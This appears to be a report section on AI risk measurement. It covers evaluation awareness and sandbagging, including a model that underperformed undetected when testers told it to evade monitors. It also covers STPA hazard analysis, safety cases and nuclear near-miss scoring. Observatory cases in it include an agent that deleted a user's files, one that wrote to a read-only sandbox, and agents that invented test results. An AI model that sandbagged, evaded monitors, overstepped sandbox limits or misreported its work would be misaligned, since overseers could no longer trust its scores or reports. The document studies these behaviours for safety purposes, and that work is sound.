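OpenAI's framework defines Critical ability in AI research by a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. If confirming the lagging indicator took three months, about three new generations of models would appear in that time.

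### Models that recognise tests

A capability score can understate what a model can do if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this if it can tell a test from ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the tendencies that now make safety testing harder in practice.

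Developers look for evaluation awareness partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This method can miss a lot. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

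OpenAI has found a related problem in Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored, which OpenAI can currently measure only when the model writes that reasoning down. The *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra controls what it writes better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing.

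That finding shows that Astra can evade monitoring, not that it does so habitually. OpenAI says its results largely come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging when its own staff used Claude Opus 5. But that is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught sandbagging, and OpenAI's result gives a reason to doubt this for models as capable as Astra. In an update to Astra's system card, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

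Evaluation awareness is most serious when a developer relies on a low score, because a model that fails a test may be unable or unwilling to do the task, and the score is the same in both cases. By contrast, a model that finds a zero-day in a test has shown the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should overcome sandbagging through better elicitation or replace the score with a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do, but someone has to suspect sandbagging first.

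The Singapore Consensus treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning that people could lose control of AI. A model's growing ability to recognise when it is being tested is one such warning, even though it makes other measurements less reliable.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Researchers run uplift studies to find out what a person can do with a model's help, which the model's score on biology questions doesn't show. These studies compare people who have AI assistance with people who don't.

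In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial's result can look very different from a benchmark score because the trial measured the effect on people, not the ability of the models. According to the Singapore Consensus, models have outperformed experts with doctorates on some biology and chemistry benchmarks. But a novice also has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer, and handle cells and liquids without contaminating them. Even perfect written advice from a model may not remove any of these difficulties.

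The result gives no evidence that AI helped people complete the series, but it doesn't show that AI was useless. With only nine completions in total, the data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by almost 80% to nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6%.

For thresholds based on human performance, a trial like this provides more direct evidence than a quiz. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while the trial's comparison group used the internet of 2025. If ordinary online tools improved between those years, the trial would find less uplift than a comparison with 2021 tools would.

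Trials also take so long that better models are released before the results are ready. If time horizons double every four months, the models on sale a year after a trial would have about eight times the time horizon of those it tested. Horizons for software tasks may not carry over to laboratory work, but a result for mid-2025 models is a weak basis for decisions about the models of late 2026. Trials are most useful for checking whether a cheaper test, such as a set of written questions, predicts what people achieve. The Singapore Consensus calls for more uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

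### What a capability threshold leaves out

Most of the factors that determine whether a capability leads to harm can change while the capability stays the same. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, point out that AI risks also depend on how companies deploy systems and on the condition of the institutions exposed to them. The same model poses a greater risk to a hospital with old software and no backups than to one that installs updates promptly.

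GPT-6.1 Terra is an example of a change in exposure. OpenAI released it in October 2026 to all subscribers on several ChatGPT plans and to outside developers. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Both models have a Critical rating for cyber and the same protections, but the cheaper model will probably attract more use, including attempts at misuse. A framework that measured only capability would record no difference between them.

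Safeguards can also get weaker while a capability rating stays the same. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which made one of OpenAI's safeguards less dependable. Under a framework that pairs each capability level with a required level of safeguard performance, as Stelling and colleagues recommend, this would be a reason to act. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to hold up against a model's ability to undermine them, but it allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, establish that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

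In November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Linking capability to a safeguard in this way would improve on thresholds for capability alone.

The company suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity early in training, long before they could run a full set of hacking tests. But perplexity is much less closely linked to any particular harm than those tests are, because models with the same perplexity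 could have very different abilities in hacking or biology.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article also reports that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. If competing companies are supposed to obey the same threshold, each needs to be able to verify the measurement in the others' models.

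## Finding hazards and measuring the safeguards against them

Whether a hospital catches an AI model's mistakes depends on how staff use the model, what information they have and which checks stand between a wrong answer and a patient. A capability test before the model's release can't show whether the hospital will catch them. Measuring the factors that matter starts with hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong.

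The *STPA Handbook* explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in detail. This method treats safety as a matter of control, in which accidents happen when people or machines fail to keep a system within safe limits.

As a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to read patients' records and draft medication doses. A pharmacist approves, changes or rejects each draft. The dispensing cabinet then compares the approved dose with limits for the patient's age and weight, and stays locked if the dose is outside them.

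### Losses, hazards and control

At the hospital, patients and staff would name death or injury from medication as losses to prevent, and might add a leak of medical records. Two hazards could lead to death or injury:

- A patient has an active order for a dose that is unsafe for them.
- A patient goes without a dose they need.

Both hazards describe the whole system. "The assistant makes an arithmetic error" would not belong on the list, because it is only one cause of an unsafe order, and analysts who started with it might overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

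The first hazard becomes the safety constraint that no patient may have an active order for an unsafe dose. Another constraint is that if an unsafe order exists, staff must find and cancel it before anyone gives the medicine. Neither constraint specifies a solution, so the hospital can still choose between better software, more pharmacists and not using the assistant.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. The pharmacist controls orders by approving them, and needs the patient's weight and test results to do it well. Above the pharmacist, a medicines committee sets the rules and should receive reports of errors. Each controller, human or machine, acts on beliefs about the patient or process it controls, which the handbook calls a process model, and many accidents start when those beliefs are wrong.

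Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a gap. For example, the analysts might notice that the pharmacist sees the assistant's draft but not the date the patient was last weighed. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, so the analysts don't assume that pharmacists follow a rule the committee issues.

### Four types of unsafe action

The analysts then take each action that a controller can perform and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four types.

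| Type | The assistant drafts a dose | The pharmacist approves an order |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It drafts nothing for a patient whose antibiotic is due | The pharmacist leaves an urgent dose unapproved |
| Wrongly given | It drafts an adult's dose for a child | The pharmacist approves a dose that is too high for the patient |
| Mistimed | It drafts a dose before the latest kidney test comes back | The pharmacist approves a second dose too soon after the first |
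| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a draft is a single event | The pharmacist lets a morphine drip run on after the patient's breathing slows |

Leveson and Thomas say these types are "provably complete". The claim covers only the types, so analysts still have to think of the situations in which they occur. A draft of 660 mg may be right for one child and dangerous for another, so every entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe.

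STPA assumes the worst case, in which the cabinet's lock also fails, so an unsafe action belongs on the list even if the lock would normally prevent it.

### Causal scenarios

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect. The explanations fall into four groups:

- The controller makes a bad decision. A pharmacist with 300 drafts to clear in a shift approves some without reading them.
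- The controller has wrong or missing information. The patient's weight is out of date.
- The right instruction doesn't arrive. The pharmacist cancels an order while the ward's computer is offline.
- The instruction arrives, but the ward does something else. A nurse sets a pump to ten times the approved rate.

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, or about 44 pounds, and somebody types 44 into a field meant for kilograms. The drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so the assistant correctly multiplies 15 by 44 and drafts 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The pharmacist checks the arithmetic and finds it right. The cabinet calculates its limits from the same record and opens. The child gets more than twice the intended dose, although the assistant, the pharmacist and the cabinet all did what the hospital asked of them.

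The scenario leads to a more specific constraint that the assistant must not draft a weight-based dose unless the weight is plausible for the patient's age. Staff can test this by giving the assistant 500 records with the wrong weight unit and counting how many doses it drafts.

### What the hospital can measure

A hospital with a list of scenarios can measure the share that have a recently tested safeguard. If analysts list 40 scenarios and staff have tested a safeguard against 30 of them in the past six months, the share is 75%. A less thorough team that listed only 32 would score 94% with the same 30 tests, so the percentage is a poor way to compare hospitals. The list is more useful for finding the ten scenarios without a recently tested safeguard.

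A safeguard can pass some tests and still work badly, so the hospital needs to measure how often it fails when needed (its failure rate per demand). Staff could plant 200 wrong drafts in the pharmacists' queue over a year and withdraw any that the pharmacists approve. If the pharmacists miss 20, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. The planted drafts should be rare and unannounced, because people probably look harder when they expect a test or when mistakes are common, which would make the measured rate too low.

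This rate is less informative about safeguards against deliberate attackers. If a filter on an AI model blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from their failures. The time skilled testers need to get past the filter is often a better measure.

How quickly staff detect and correct a problem also matters. An unsafe order is a hazard from the moment the pharmacist approves it until somebody cancels it. If the next dose is due in four hours, staff who usually find and cancel unsafe orders within one hour protect most patients, while staff who usually need five hours protect few. The hospital can use its own logs to calculate separately how long staff take to notice an unsafe order and how long they take to cancel it.

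The override rate is the share of drafts that pharmacists change. If it falls from 8% in January to 2% in June, the assistant may have improved, or the pharmacists may have stopped reading carefully. If they also miss more of the planted drafts in June, inattention is at least part of the explanation. The hospital should also record how often staff bypass the cabinet's lock. If most of the lock's alarms are false and staff bypass nine out of ten, the lock protects few patients, however accurate its limits are.

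The hospital can also monitor the assumptions behind its analysis, as Leveson recommends for refineries. The weight scenario depends on how good the records are, so staff could track the share of weights more than a month old. That share could rise for weeks before a patient gets a wrong dose, and staff can lower it by weighing patients. Of the hospital's measurements, this share comes closest to passing all three tests for a leading indicator. For it to pass the linkage test, the hospital would need to check that drafts based on old weights are wrong more often.

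### When safeguards fail together

Engineers often use a simple product to estimate how many mistakes get past several layers of protection:

$$\text{harmful events a year} = \text{initiating events a year} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

An initiating event is a mistake or fault that would lead to harm if nothing stopped it, and each $p$ is the probability that one safeguard fails when someone needs it. Suppose that the assistant writes 200 dangerously wrong drafts a year, the pharmacists miss 10% of them and the cabinet misses 5% of what it checks:

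$$200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1$$

One wrong dose a year would reach a patient. But the calculation assumes that the cabinet is no more likely to miss a dose that the pharmacists have missed. The child's wrong weight shows why that may be false, since it misleads both. Suppose that a shared cause like this defeats both safeguards in 2% of cases, and that they fail independently in the other 98%. The number of wrong doses that reach a patient becomes

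$$200 \times 0.02 + 200 \times 0.98 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 4 + 0.98 \approx 5$$

| What the hospital would find | Safeguards fail independently | Shared cause defeats both in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' failure rate, tested alone | 10% | 11.8% |
| Cabinet's failure rate, tested alone | 5% | 6.9% |
| Wrong doses that the cabinet stops in a year | 19 | 18.6 |
| Cabinet's failure rate on doses that the pharmacists missed | 5% | 21% |
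| Wrong doses that reach a patient in a year | 1 | 5 |

A hospital that tested each safeguard alone would see each failure rate rise by about two percentage points. If it multiplied the two rates, it would expect 1.6 wrong doses a year to reach patients, when five would. The number of doses the cabinet stops would hardly change, so tracking it wouldn't reveal the problem either. To find the problem before patients are hurt, testers have to send planted drafts past the pharmacists and count how many of the missed ones the cabinet catches.

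The calculation also suggests that the hospital would gain more from reducing the shared failures than from reducing the pharmacists' ordinary misses. If it halved the pharmacists' ordinary miss rate to 5%, about 4.5 wrong doses a year would still get through. If it instead halved the shared failures by checking weights on admission, three would.

Safeguards have failed together in practice. The *STPA Handbook* describes aircraft batteries that the manufacturer expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Fans and valves should have kept the smoke out of the passenger cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered their controls. An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another has to consider a similar risk, because models with similar training may overlook the same things.

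### The dispute over probabilities

Leveson and other supporters of STPA distrust such calculations, particularly for software and organisations. Their first objection is that estimating a failure rate requires failures to be random but follow a stable pattern. Worn valves fail this way, so engineers can estimate how often they will fail. According to the handbook, software and humans do not. A flawed program makes the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, and a pharmacist's mistakes depend on workload, training and what the screen shows.

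Another objection is that accidents can happen when no part fails. The handbook's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew about the signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the spacecraft's parts would have had no rate for this, because the software met its requirements.

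Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Past accidents involved older systems, and even an unchanged design may operate under new conditions. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) extends the criticism to fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment, which rest on assumptions about accident causes that she considers no longer complete.

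Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each route to harm is and how severe the result would be. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events most likely to damage a reactor's core. Kanki, Marx and Hale describe in *Socio-Technical Probabilistic Risk Assessment* how managers in aerospace and healthcare have extended it to risks that involve people and organisations.

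In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept much of the criticism. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they can't do this with a neural network. An AI system may also find ways to fail that nobody anticipated, so its failure rate can change over time. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to estimate in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. In the hospital, an assessor might put the number of wrong doses at between one and ten a year. Both estimates from the layered-protection formula fall in that band, so wrongly assuming that the safeguards are independent would not change the assessor's answer, but the band would not expose the mistake either.

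A program that never varies can still have a failure rate, because its mistakes depend on the cases it meets, and those vary. This weakens the objection about software. Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 doses a year, 90,000 for adults and 10,000 for children. If 0.1% of the adults' doses and 1.1% of the children's are wrong, there are 90 plus 110, or 200, wrong drafts. If the hospital expands its children's ward and the children's share doubles to 20,000 of the 100,000 doses, the total rises to 80 plus 220, or 300, although nobody has changed the assistant. The failure rate depends on both the assistant and its patients, so Leveson is right that a past rate may not hold once the patients change.

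The dispute therefore depends largely on how quickly conditions change compared with how quickly someone can measure again. A hospital with 100,000 drafts a year can remeasure its error rate after each software update, so it can use the rate to guide its decisions. An estimate of how often companies' safety cultures collapse would be much harder to defend, because companies differ and there are few comparable cases.

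The hospital also needs some idea of how often each scenario occurs to choose what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but that doesn't help much if most of the 40 scenarios end in a patient's death and the budget covers five repairs. However, the calculation that assumed two independent safeguards was wrong because it left out the shared weight record, and STPA is meant to find scenarios like that. The hospital would do best to use STPA to find the routes to harm and then measure how often the common ones occur.

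### Evidence that hazard analysis finds problems

Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024), an article published by the computing association USENIX, gives the example of a rightsizer, a program that tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces a service's quota if it consistently uses less than it has. One unsafe action is to cut a quota below what the service needs. When engineers asked why that might happen, they saw that the rightsizer relied on a complicated calculation of current use. If the result were too low, the rightsizer would leave the service without enough capacity while working as designed.

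This had already happened in 2021. The rightsizer received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. As a precaution, the system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one had arranged for it to send a notification. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. According to USENIX, Google's engineers have since found that they often understand the feedback paths into a program less well than the commands it sends out.

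The incident also shows why hazards can give earlier warning than failures. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before anything broke, which was ample time to correct a quota. The same point appears in the slides for a Google talk at SREcon (2025), an engineering conference: "Hazard states give you time".

Google reports that each analysis takes engineer-weeks, and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers could then address before any outage. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers explain that the method can expose design flaws before anyone writes code. They also say Google is adapting it to be more practical for commercial software, which suggests that the full procedure is laborious.

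These reports show that engineers using STPA find many plausible problems, but not how many of those problems would have caused an outage or how many a simpler review would have found. The *STPA Handbook* goes further, claiming that in every comparison with older methods STPA found all of their scenarios and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts studied a system that had had an accident they hadn't heard about, and only STPA identified the cause. Those comparisons are a good test because the analysts couldn't work backwards from a known answer. But the claim comes from the method's developers, who cite workshops at their own university, and finding more scenarios may not prevent more accidents. Google could strengthen the evidence by publishing how many later outages in the systems it analysed were already on its lists.

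### From an attribute to a harm

Machine learning researchers already have hundreds of measures of whether AI systems are fair, private or transparent. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, examined 791 of them from 257 papers to see how they relate to hazards and harms. Rismani had already published work in 2023 on using safety engineering to find sources of social harm in AI systems. The 2025 study takes its idea of a hazard from the same tradition, and links each measure to harm by a chain:

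1. An attribute is a property that somebody can observe, such as the accuracy of the assistant's drafts for each age group.
2. A measure puts a number on it, such as the share of children's drafts outside the safe range.
3. A criterion is the level at which the number becomes unacceptable, such as one draft in 1,000.
4. A hazard exists when the attribute is outside acceptable bounds, so that children get unsafe drafts too often.
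5. The harm is what people suffer as a result, such as an overdose.

Only 213 of the measures in the papers, or 27%, came with an explicit criterion, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. One rule of thumb in the papers is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Without a criterion, the hospital would know that 0.4% of children's drafts were wrong but not whether that was enough to switch the assistant off.

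No paper followed a measurement of one component through to a harm that users experienced, or discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output and 25% how people interacted with the output, with some covering more than one. Few measures covered a whole system, and most of those concerned its energy use. The hospital's patients depend heavily on what the pharmacist does with a draft, which a test of the model alone can't capture. One of the more relevant measures Rismani and colleagues found is the acceptance rate, the share of an AI system's suggestions that people follow. They link it to the hazard that users rely on the system too much.

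The findings cover academic computing papers collected up to early 2024, so they exclude later work and companies' private measurements. Sorting the measures also took judgement. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 and agreed on an approach, then the lead author coded most of the rest. A different team might have counted somewhat more or fewer criteria, but it is less likely to have found many papers that followed a measure through to harm. That requires records of what happened to users, which few academics have. A hospital has such records and could check whether medication injuries are more common in weeks with more wrong drafts.

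### Safety cases that rely on tests at release

Some industries require companies to present their evidence of safety in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that the safety cases proposed for frontier AI have drifted away from this practice. Aircraft engineers justify the claim that an engine is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that make dangerous failures unlikely, and tests such as firing birds at the engine are one step among many. In the frontier AI papers that Feakins and colleagues review, the argument is mostly that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing dangerous enough to stop its release.

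One of Feakins and colleagues' main examples is an influential 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose stated focus is deployment decisions. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a template that uses test evidence to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but includes no argument for why that evidence is enough. In another paper, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues imply that a developer's safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues reply that a more capable and less transparent model needs a safer organisation around it.

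The papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise contain partial answers. Clymer and colleagues write that developers could adapt the paper's framework to decide whether to continue training. Marie Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety across a system's whole life, and Hilton and colleagues propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases would hide how decisions at one stage affect the next. But a case for each stage would at least make a developer explain its training choices before release, and the developer could link the cases.

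The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think this is a fair criticism of a document written at the end of development to justify a decision. They think a proper safety case would gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

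A stronger defence of tests is that developers can't yet calculate how a model will behave from its training data, the way an engineer can calculate how much stress a turbine blade will bear from its shape and material. Developers therefore need tests to show whether their design decisions worked. In Feakins and colleagues' own example, which aims to reduce the risk that a model helps with chemical or biological weapons, they start with the training data, which is too large for developers to remove every dangerous fact. They then add training on human feedback, which is imperfect, and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

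The figure that Feakins and colleagues cite for deliberative alignment concerns a different problem, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that the method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is evidence about a design decision, but it comes from tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Feakins and colleagues are right that such a result belongs in a safety case alongside the reasons for the decision. It is also more informative than simply failing to find scheming, because the testers knew that the behaviour occurred without the safeguard and could measure how much the safeguard reduced it.

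A design decision can sometimes remove the need to estimate a failure rate. If the hospital reads weights directly from scales that record only kilograms, nobody can enter pounds by mistake. Feakins and colleagues follow the usual order in safety engineering, which is to eliminate a hazard if possible, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then have a named person accept and document the remaining risk. The British rule they recommend requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the person responsible may stop reducing it only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

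The British rule is hard to apply to the largest AI risks, because it works only if somebody puts a finite value on the loss and estimates how likely it is. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest the rule as a way round this. But if the severity really were infinite, no finite cost would be disproportionate, and nobody could ever release the model.

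## Near misses by AI agents in 2026 and what earlier measurements had shown

A near miss is a failure that happened but hurt nobody, so it falls between the possible failures that a hazard analysis covers and the harmful ones that an incident count covers. When an agent gets out of its sandbox and does no damage, the safeguard has failed in practice, so nobody has to argue that the scenario is realistic. The developer also still has time to repair the safeguard before another agent causes harm.

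A simple count of near misses treats them all alike, although some come much closer to disaster than others. An agent whose request to an outside server is blocked by a firewall counts the same as one that reaches a company's customer records. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by estimating how close each event came to disaster.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores a near miss

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but after about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and stopped the leak. Eighteen months later, the corresponding valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake and took more than two hours to stop the leak. Part of the core melted. The same company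 had designed both reactors. One of its engineers had urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to find events like the one at Davis-Besse. Its analysts score an event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. To calculate this, they use a computer model of the plant that includes the failure rates of its important pumps, valves and generators. They mark whatever failed during the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and recalculate the chance of core damage.

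Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The analysts treat both failures as certain. If the other generator fails one time in 20, and operators then fail to restore power in time one time in 50, the score is

$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

Even if the other generator started without trouble, the analysts use its usual failure rate, because they want to know how easily the event could have ended worse. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000.

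Analysts can also score a hazard that no event has tested. Suppose inspectors discover that a valve has been broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, and that the fault raises the chance of core damage from one in 100,000 a year to one in 10,000. The added probability is (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 0.2, or 18 in a million, so the broken valve counts as a precursor even though the plant never needed the valve. This puts hazards and near misses on the same scale. However, the score depends on the model, so it excludes any route to core damage that the modellers left out. Leveson criticises probabilistic methods in general for the same reason.

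### What an AI version would need

An AI version would need a defined end state to score near misses against. Core damage has an agreed physical definition, and it comes before harm to the public because the containment building can still hold the radioactive material. No equivalent exists for AI agents. "An agent controls computers outside the laboratory and its operators cannot shut it down within a day" would be specific enough to use, although people would disagree about the one-day limit.

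The analysts would also need failure rates for the safeguards that remain after the first one fails. Suppose an agent has left its sandbox. If the developer's monitors miss 20% of escapes, the target's defences miss 30% of intrusions, and responders fail to contain 10% of those that get through, the chance of reaching the end state is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%. But unlike a broken generator, an agent may look for weaknesses in the remaining safeguards. If this agent could evade the monitors half the time, the chance would be 1.5%. Developers would therefore have to test the remaining safeguards against the agent that escaped, not an average one.

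American nuclear plants must report significant events to the NRC, usually within 60 days, and the NRC can compare the number of precursors with the number of years reactors have run. AI developers would need a similar duty to report near misses and how many times their agents ran. Most AI reporting laws apply only after harm occurs, so outsiders currently have to find many near misses themselves.

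### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for misbehaving AI systems in posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how it works:

1. Software collects posts that mention an AI system together with a word suggesting misbehaviour or an expression of shock. The post must include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers want a transcript and not just a complaint. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this produced 3,391,950 posts.
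2. A cheap language model discards the posts that are clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its screenshots and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that the evidence is clear and that a mundane error is a less plausible explanation than scheming or something related to it. Posts that scored 5 or more numbered 895.
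4. The researchers merge posts about the same event, which left 698 cases.

The cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues call "scheming-related incidents" include harms, near misses and misbehaviour that threatened nobody. One agent deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. OpenAI's coding agent recognised that it was in a read-only sandbox but wrote a file to disk anyway, with no reported damage. Other agents invented test results to please their users.

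The number of cases rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the second step rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. However, these comparisons don't measure how much people used agents. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9, and if agent use also grew 2.9-fold in those five months, the rate of misbehaviour per use did not change. Several popular agent products came out during the period, so growth on that scale is plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

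The automated scoring is another source of uncertainty. To check it, two experts scored 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to detect a rare error. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in 1,000 irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. The total also depends heavily on the cutoff, since 516 of the 698 cases scored exactly 5. The growth is more reliable than the total, because a constant error rate can't explain a 4.9-fold rise in cases when the number of posts rose only 1.7-fold.

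The people who post also aren't typical. According to Eastern Eye, most of the cases recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work. An agent that misbehaved in a bank or a hospital would appear only if an employee noticed, understood what had happened and was free to publish a screenshot.

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) relays the Observatory's later figures of 158 cases in June and 306 in July. June's rate was about 5.3 a day, half the March peak of 10.5. The rate reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Publicity may explain part of the increase, because news of the attack on Hugging Face broke on 16 July and could have prompted people to look for strange behaviour and post about it.

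The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that most of the July cases did no significant harm, although researchers saw more severe deception in a growing share of them. The OECD's monitor labels all of the month's cases as one incident. The software-generated explanation in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* describes the harms as "direct and significant". Anyone using that entry would count more than 300 events as one and treat minor misbehaviour as harm.

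Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose that behaviours such as ignoring instructions can serve as leading indicators, as near misses do in aviation. The link to a larger loss is much stronger for some cases than for others. An agent that gets round a block on deleting files to finish its task is doing, on a small scale, what an agent does when it leaves a sandbox to finish its task. A lie about having fixed a bug is weaker evidence that an agent would leave a sandbox. The Observatory would give a more useful warning of escapes if it published a separate count of agents that got past a technical restriction.

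### Seven warning indicators

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence analysts use to warn of attacks. The analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an attack, then watch for them. The paper, published by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists seven indicators, meaning signs that would be worrying, and uses "indication" for documented evidence of one.

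| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to follow instructions |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing its operators to get round their control |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by lying or leaving things out |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what it may have |
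| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that looked right in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned as people continue to use and update it |

The think tank also defines warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental failure of control. Level 1 indications come only from research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers "isolated production incidents or multiple research findings converging on the same indicator", and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread production incidents, at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

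An observer can use the seven indicators to classify an event, but the levels are less useful for warning. The think tank wrote in February 2026 that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. On that evidence, the world had arguably reached Level 2 by then. The levels also need to trigger specific actions to pass the third test for a leading indicator, and the think tank says it will publish strategies for reducing the risk at a later date.

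### The attack on Hugging Face and two similar cases

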